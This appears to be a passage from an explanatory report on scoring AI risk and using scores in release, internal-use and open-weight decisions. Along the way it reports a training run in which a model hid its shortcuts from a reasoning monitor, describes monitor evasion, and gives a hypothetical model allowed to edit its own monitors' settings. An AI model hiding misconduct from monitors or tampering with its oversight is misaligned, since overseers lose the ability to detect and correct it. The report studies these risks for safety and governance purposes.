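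Developers who test their own models are in a similar position. A regulator could let them use their own risk estimates, subject to a minimum set at a fixed percentage of an independent estimate. This would work only for quantities with a true zero, such as expected losses in dollars. On a 0 to 10 capability scale, where zero is arbitrary, it would make more sense to limit the gap between the two scores. The regulator would also need an independent method good enough to serve as the standard, which banking has and AI mostly lacks.

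Mehta, whose scheme borrows from bank regulation, proposes another defence against gaming. Most requirements would depend on measurements taken over weeks or months rather than on whether a model is above a fixed line on one day. Crossing a dangerous-capability threshold would still tighten the controls at once.

### Shortcuts a model stopped mentioning

Training can distort a score even when nobody intends to manipulate it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting credit for a task without properly doing it) accidentally also covered the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, which looked like progress, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

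*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61% refers to how often the model used words connected with cheating. Over the same period, signs of cheating in its solutions became 26% more common.

If shortcuts rose by 26%, there were 1,260 at the end for every 1,000 at the start, and the number taken silently would have roughly quadrupled, from 112 to 459. A conduct score based on the model's words would have improved by more than half even though the model's conduct got worse.

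The penalty is the likely cause, because in a comparable run without it, the model's mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger ones. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Monitors rely on that reasoning to find misconduct, so training against it damages the measurement even when it is meant to make the model safer.

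Training can also improve a score by fixing the underlying problem. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to reduce the three misaligned motives on which it scored worst, keeping the training examples separate from the 400 test cases. Its failure rate fell from 32% to 25%, and its average score on ordinary ability tests barely changed. Training on all five motives reduced failures by the same amount but lowered ability scores more. When the team also warned the monitor about the evasion methods the model was best at, failures fell to 22%. These gains were modest and came from one model on scenarios that share the score's design, but they extended beyond the training examples.

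A scorer can check whether a better score reflects a real improvement by comparing results on a public test with those on a private one, such as Gray Swan's. Suppose a developer's new safeguards cut the share of successful attacks from 6% to 1% on a public test, but only from 6% to 5% on a fresh private one. Most of the improvement would be specific to the public test. The private test loses its value once developers learn what it contains, so the scorer has to keep replacing it.

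A private test helps only with weaknesses that someone has thought to measure. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model because the benchmark for this didn't exist yet. Scorers therefore need to run new tests on older models that are still in use, and to lower scores based on reasoning the model could have shaped.

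## Using scores in release and deployment decisions

A score helps with a decision only if someone has already decided what to do at each score level. Ziosi and colleagues describe this step, risk evaluation, as comparing a risk with criteria chosen beforehand and deciding whether to accept it or reduce it further. Developers' policies and the laws that apply to developers base this decision on thresholds, written arguments and judgment. None of the five sets of rules compared below relies on a composite score.

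### Five sets of rules

| Rules | Threshold | What the developer must do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Four levels of capability or use | Explain in writing whether the benefits justify the risks | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | High and Critical, in three categories | Show that safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
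| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) | Critical capability levels | Write a safety case | An "appropriate governance function" |
| EU Code of Practice | Risk tiers that the developer defines | Determine whether the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin | The developer, under the EU AI Office's supervision |
| California's SB 53 | Thresholds that the developer defines | Publish a framework and follow it | The developer |

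Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) was still current on 2 December, according to Anthropic's web page on the policy (2026). Two of its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one the automation of research, and one misaligned models in high-stakes settings. For each threshold, the policy lists what Anthropic plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide standard is a "strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely, which Anthropic does not promise to provide if its competitors don't.

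The misalignment threshold covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. Because it depends on how people use a model as well as on what the model can do, it comes closer to including dependency than anything else in the three company policies.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy tied each threshold to a fixed list of safeguards. Anthropic now considers such lists too rigid for future models and prefers to specify what a developer has to argue. It acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. In February 2026, Anthropic conceded that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

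The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the case for going ahead is largely that the model's marginal risk is low, meaning that it adds little to the danger from other developers' models.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the High level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The first version had four levels and combined each model's category ratings into an overall rating equal to the worst of them. The 2025 version keeps only the top two levels.

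OpenAI applied the policy under uncertainty in August 2026. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on several days of tests and experts' assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a forthcoming model. OpenAI had not established that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold, so it was in effect using the dangerous end of an uncertain range.

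Google DeepMind also starts with capability thresholds. When a model reaches one, staff write a safety case for its safeguards, and a governance body decides whether to accept it. Version 3 of the company's Frontier Safety Framework extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

The EU Code of Practice comes closest to requiring an overall verdict. Signatories must determine whether each systemic risk and the overall systemic risk are acceptable, but the code gives no formula for combining the individual risks. If the risks are unacceptable, the developer must reduce them before going ahead and may have to restrict or withdraw the model.

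SB 53 sets no maximum level of risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident, and it lets developers choose their own thresholds. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning behind the law. Companies have much of the expertise, so they design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have similar frameworks.

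Two companies can therefore comply with the same law while accepting different amounts of risk. Even a single company may use two definitions of catastrophic risk. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets the Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026). The framework notes that OpenAI's older policy may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the legal compute thresholds.

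### The case for a common score

Written arguments are hard to compare. The misalignment part of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report takes up more than 65 pages, and another developer might organise its case differently. A regulator with 30 new models and enough staff to examine five needs some way to choose. A composite score would be a reasonable first filter, provided the regulator also shortlisted any model that failed a gate.

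A score would also make developers easier to hold to account. If a company published one before each release, a journalist who hadn't mastered its threat models could still ask why the score had risen from 4 to 6. A limit on the score, set in advance, would bind executives who might later persuade themselves that an exception was safe, which is easier to do when the decision rests on a long argument.

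A common hazard scale would also give developers and governments the same words for the same danger. Anthropic gives this as a reason for its jailbreak severity scale, and Tse and colleagues cite a United Nations panel's call for shared, standardised risk thresholds. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, makes a related case for the Low and Medium levels that OpenAI removed. Those levels may have had little effect on decisions, but they let readers place models on a scale from 0 (no danger) to 4 (critical) and discuss the points in between.

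Most of these benefits come from using the same anchors for every developer, which does not require merging the factors. Hurricane categories, for example, rate wind speed from 1 to 5 and leave out flooding and the number of people in the storm's path. Officials combine the category with local information before ordering an evacuation. An AI scale could also rate one kind of capability, such as offensive hacking, in the same way for every model. Developers and governments would find it much harder to agree on a common composite, because they would also have to agree on the weights.

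### What a total leaves out

A total risk score does not measure a model's benefits. Suppose two models both score 6, but one finds serious flaws in hospital software and the other writes slightly better advertisements. The first may be worth more risk, which is why Anthropic's policy requires a judgment about benefits as well as an assessment of harm.

The score also leaves out what people can already do without the new model. Suppose 1,000 attackers each have a 3% chance of success with the new model. If a free rival model already gives them a 2% chance, the new model adds 10 successful attacks on average. If their existing tools give them only a 0.5% chance, it adds 25, even though its capability score is the same.

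Judging each release by its marginal risk can also allow too much total risk. If ten successive releases each raise the total risk by 10%, it ends up 2.6 times as high (1.1 to the tenth power), though each developer could truthfully say that its own release added little. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend as well as each release. The safeguard in Anthropic's policy is to acknowledge high absolute risk even when the company's own contribution is small.

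Irreversibility matters because a developer may learn more after its first decision. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. It would bring $2 billion in benefits over its first year and, if dangerous, would also do $10 billion of harm, both spread evenly over the year. Three months of testing would show whether it is dangerous. If the developer instead offered the model as a hosted service and it was dangerous, the developer would discover this and withdraw it after one month.

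| Choice | Expected net benefit in the first year |
|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | $1.0 billion |
| Test for three months, then publish the weights if the model is safe | $1.35 billion |
| Offer a hosted service now and withdraw it if the model is dangerous | $1.73 billion |

Publishing immediately looks worthwhile on its own, but both alternatives are better because they let the developer act on what it learns. The example assumes a hosted service brings the same benefits as published weights. If publishing brought enough extra benefit, the ranking could change.

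The people who gain from a release may not bear its risks. Suppose a release would earn its developer $300 million and bring customers another $100 million, but has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion in harm. The expected harm is $500 million, which exceeds the $400 million in total benefits. But if the developer could pay at most $10 billion in damages before going bankrupt, its own expected loss is only $100 million. It would still expect to gain $200 million, and outsiders would bear most of the harm.

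Adding these four considerations to the composite score would turn it into a cost-benefit analysis and hide the most disputed judgments in the weights. People who believe a stranger's safety should never be traded for a company's revenue need to see that trade to object to it.

### Restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the general public. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could use the model to secure their software. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later wrote that the model proved AI systems were now tools "of global and national strategic consequence".

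A cyber capability score would have supported holding the model back, but it could not have shown whether to withhold it from everyone or give it to defenders first. That choice depended on how many flaws defenders could fix before attackers got a similar model. AISI estimated in mid-2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months in cyber capability, which gives a rough idea of the time available.

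A composite score might have been misleading. Suppose a scorer had given the model 9 for capability, 4 for control weakness, 3 for governance weakness and 1 for dependency, because hardly anyone had built it into a service yet. The average would have been 4.25, below the middle of the scale, for a model that its developer considered too dangerous for general release.

A common cyber scale would have been more useful. If Anthropic had announced that it restricts models above a certain level on that scale, other developers could have adopted the same level or explained why they disagreed. Outsiders could also have asked what would have to change before Anthropic widened access.

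### The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5, a safeguarded successor, in June. The Commerce Department, which administers many US export controls, ordered the company to suspend the model. According to The Next Web, the government's stated concern was a jailbreak published on X on 10 June that allegedly bypassed the model's safety controls. Anthropic replied that the technique had produced only "minor, previously known vulnerabilities". By 15 June, the company had sent senior staff to Washington to negotiate.

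The two sides disagreed about how much one technique added to what attackers could already do. A composite score would not have helped much, because one new jailbreak would barely have changed it. FAR.AI's tests that summer found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, so a composite might have looked reassuring throughout the dispute.

A shared severity scale would have been more relevant. If Anthropic's description was right, the technique gave attackers nothing new and would rate at the bottom of the company's own scale. If the technique found flaws that other tools missed, it would rate higher. An independent assessor with access to the technique could have tested which account was correct. Anthropic published its scale only when it restored access, so neither side had agreed to the criteria before the dispute. Even with an agreed rating, the government would still have had to decide how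 severe a jailbreak must be to justify a suspension.

Anthropic now sorts requests to Fable 5 into four categories:

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a system's defences by breaking in | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
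| Benign | Fixing known flaws | Allow |

The second category shows why a model's score can't settle every question about access. A professional hired to test a bank's defences and a criminal attacking the same bank may send identical requests. The professional has permission, which the developer can check only by finding out who its customers are.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next models from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no specific incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights.

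Anthropic had made two other decisions that are easy to confuse with this one. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, and had delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei on both decisions but describes the six-week delay as a delay to a public release. Ortutay and Constantin both make clear that it applies to pretraining.

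Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so any capability score for it would be a forecast. Scores could still have measured whether Anthropic was ready to train it. The company intends to extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, but neither Ortutay nor Constantin reports any criteria for deciding that. Anthropic could have published targets, such as which attackers its security must stop and what share of staged attacks its monitors must catch. Outsiders would then know in January whether it had met the targets or lowered them.

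Such targets would matter most to people who distrust the company. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that, days before Anthropic's stock market debut in November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that it was not a safe AI lab. People who share that view have little reason to accept Anthropic's own satisfaction as the test. But a company that sets its own targets can choose ones it is about to meet, so someone else would have to judge whether they were demanding enough.

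A readiness score would also not have measured how much competitive lead the delay used up. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what competitors do with the time, which is partly why *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) asks for an industry-wide law.

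Amodei has proposed blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. The required level of control would therefore depend on a model's capability. He prefers this to limiting computing power for AI research because it would reward companies for building safer technology.

### Internal use as a separate decision

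A model that a developer uses only internally has fewer users, but some of them can give it access to training code, safety research and the company's own monitors. A control score based on public jailbreak tests is a poor measure of the risks this access creates. A separate score for internal use would give more weight to how the model behaves, what permissions it has, how well monitors work and how easily staff could stop using the model.

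Anthropic's policy gives the company 30 days to publish a new analysis after it determines that an internal model's risks significantly exceed those it has already analysed publicly. This rule covers risks from high-stakes misalignment and automated research. The model may already be in use when the analysis appears, in which case the analysis is a check on a decision Anthropic has already made. Anthropic's August report also describes a review before internal deployment.

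The policy recommends stricter standards for the industry once AI can automate or dramatically accelerate research. A developer should then be able to argue that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. The controls would have to restrict everyone, including the chief executive. A governance score that gave full marks for executive approval would not reflect the risk that executives themselves misuse the models.

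Anthropic may already have reached that point. According to Constantin, the company said in November that it had met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up research, but in a securities filing that month it said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR had found it plausible that models in use in July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Under the policy, once Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the main threshold, it must get an external review of any significantly redacted risk report that covers such a model.

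Anthropic is also trying a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at improving later models. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days for a significantly more powerful model. A fixed wait is easy to check and doesn't depend on a disputed score, but it helps only if staff use the time to look for problems and can extend it when they find one. Two weeks may be too short to detect behaviour that appears only during long projects.

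The law is beginning to cover internal use too. SB 53 requires large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Amodei wants federal law to require a risk assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or deploys one internally.

### Publishing the weights

Publishing weights needs its own decision because a developer can later open a closed model but can't close an open one. Tse and colleagues adapt the green, yellow and red zones to this choice:

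| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that others have modified maliciously | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring of the effects |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with further measures | Release in stages, give access only to vetted users, or host the model while evaluating publication |
| Red | The model crosses a line for unacceptable harm | Suspend or postpone release |

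A model can be acceptable as a hosted service but too dangerous to release with open weights. Tse and colleagues therefore set a lower capability threshold for open-weight release. They also distinguish four groups who might use the weights: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to those of a model developer. Once the weights are public, the developer can't choose which of these groups use them.

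How much testing a model needs depends on how it compares with models already available. A model that exceeds the best closed models needs the most intensive evaluation before release, an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterwards. One that matches them needs standardised tests, and one well below them can have lighter checks.

If new evidence puts a model in the red zone after its weights are published, the developer cannot withdraw it and has to work with hosting platforms, software companies and others to limit the harm. The framework recommends testing again when a developer changes the training data, tools or method of release, but for open weights the test before publication is the most valuable.

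Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is among the most durable safeguards, because users can't reactivate knowledge the model never learned. They can still supply the missing information themselves or give the model a search tool, so a scorer should test the model with such help before giving it a low capability score.

### A procedure for making the decision

A developer, regulator or large customer could combine scores with judgment as follows:

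1. List the realistic options, including a delay, access for selected users, internal use, a public service and publication of the weights.
2. Apply gates to each threat path under each option, using the unfavourable end of every uncertain range.
3. For the options that pass, show the factor profile with its ranges.
4. Write the argument for the preferred option. It should cover benefits, rival models, reversibility and who would bear the harm.
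5. Give the evidence to independent reviewers who have enough access to test it and the right to publish their disagreement.
6. Before going ahead, set triggers for withdrawing the model and for scoring it again.

The gates come before the argument so that a large expected profit can't make up for a missing safeguard. An option that passes them may still be a poor choice, because the model may bring too little benefit to justify even a small risk.

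Independent review needs protection from the company's interests. Anthropic's policy bars outside reviewers from having a financial interest in the company and lets them criticise its reasoning publicly, subject to confidentiality. But Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's assessment of research at the company. A decision record should therefore state which conclusions depend on evidence that outsiders can't see.

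### The procedure applied to one model

Alder is a hypothetical model from a developer with 300 engineers. On a scale where 10 is the most dangerous, its capability scores are 7 to 9 for cyberattacks, 4 to 6 for biological weapons and 5 to 7 for sabotage by the model itself.

The developer uses one gate. If capability could be 7 or more on a threat path, control weakness on that path must be no higher than 3, even at the top of its range. The gate therefore applies to cyberattacks and sabotage. These are the control weakness scores for four options:

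| Option | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons | Sabotage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | 8–10 | 8–10 | 7–9 | Fails |
| Offer a service to anyone | 3–5 | 2–3 | 2–3 | Fails on cyberattacks |
| Offer a service to 50 vetted security firms | 1–3 | 1–2 | 2–3 | Passes |
| Let the developer's own engineers use it | 1–2 | 1–2 | 3–5 | Fails on sabotage |

The firms' service passes, but internal use fails because the engineers plan to let Alder edit training code and the settings of its own monitors. Internal use would also pass if the developer removed those permissions and the sabotage range in a new test was 2 to 3.

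The developer's governance weakness is 3 to 5. Dependency for the public service would be 1 to 3 at first. The midpoints of these ranges and the cyber scores give the public service an average of (8 + 4 + 4 + 2) / 4 = 4.5. A reader who saw only this average would not know that the service fails a gate.

The developer prefers to offer the model to the security firms. In a trial, the firms used it to fix 400 serious flaws a month. Experts expect a comparable open-weight model in about six months, so at that rate the firms could fix about 2,400 before then. The developer can also close the firms' accounts, whereas it could not withdraw published weights. Most of the benefit goes to the firms' customers, while people who run other software would bear much of the harm from a leak or misuse. The developer therefore agrees to pay for the firms to check widely used free software as well.

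An outside reviewer finds that contractors at two of the firms share login details. This raises the top of the cyber control range from 3 to 4, so the option now fails its gate. The developer requires a separate hardware key for each user and asks the reviewer to repeat the test. The range returns to 1 to 3, and the reviewer publishes both results.

Before launch, the developer writes a plan to suspend the service if a critical jailbreak remains open for more than 24 hours or if someone uses an account in an attack. Suspending the service won't stop someone who has stolen the weights, so the plan also names the authorities and software companies the developer must warn if that happens.

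It will score Alder again after three months, or sooner if the model gets new tools, a larger test budget reveals more ability, or someone completes a biological uplift study. The release of a comparable open-weight model would also prompt a review, because wider access to Alder would then add less to what attackers already had, even though Alder's capability score would stay the same.

The firms also have to work without Alder for one day every three months. If a firm can't keep its essential services running that day, the developer will limit the firm to using Alder for non-essential work until it can. If essential services depended on Alder, the developer might hesitate to shut it down when a trigger required it.
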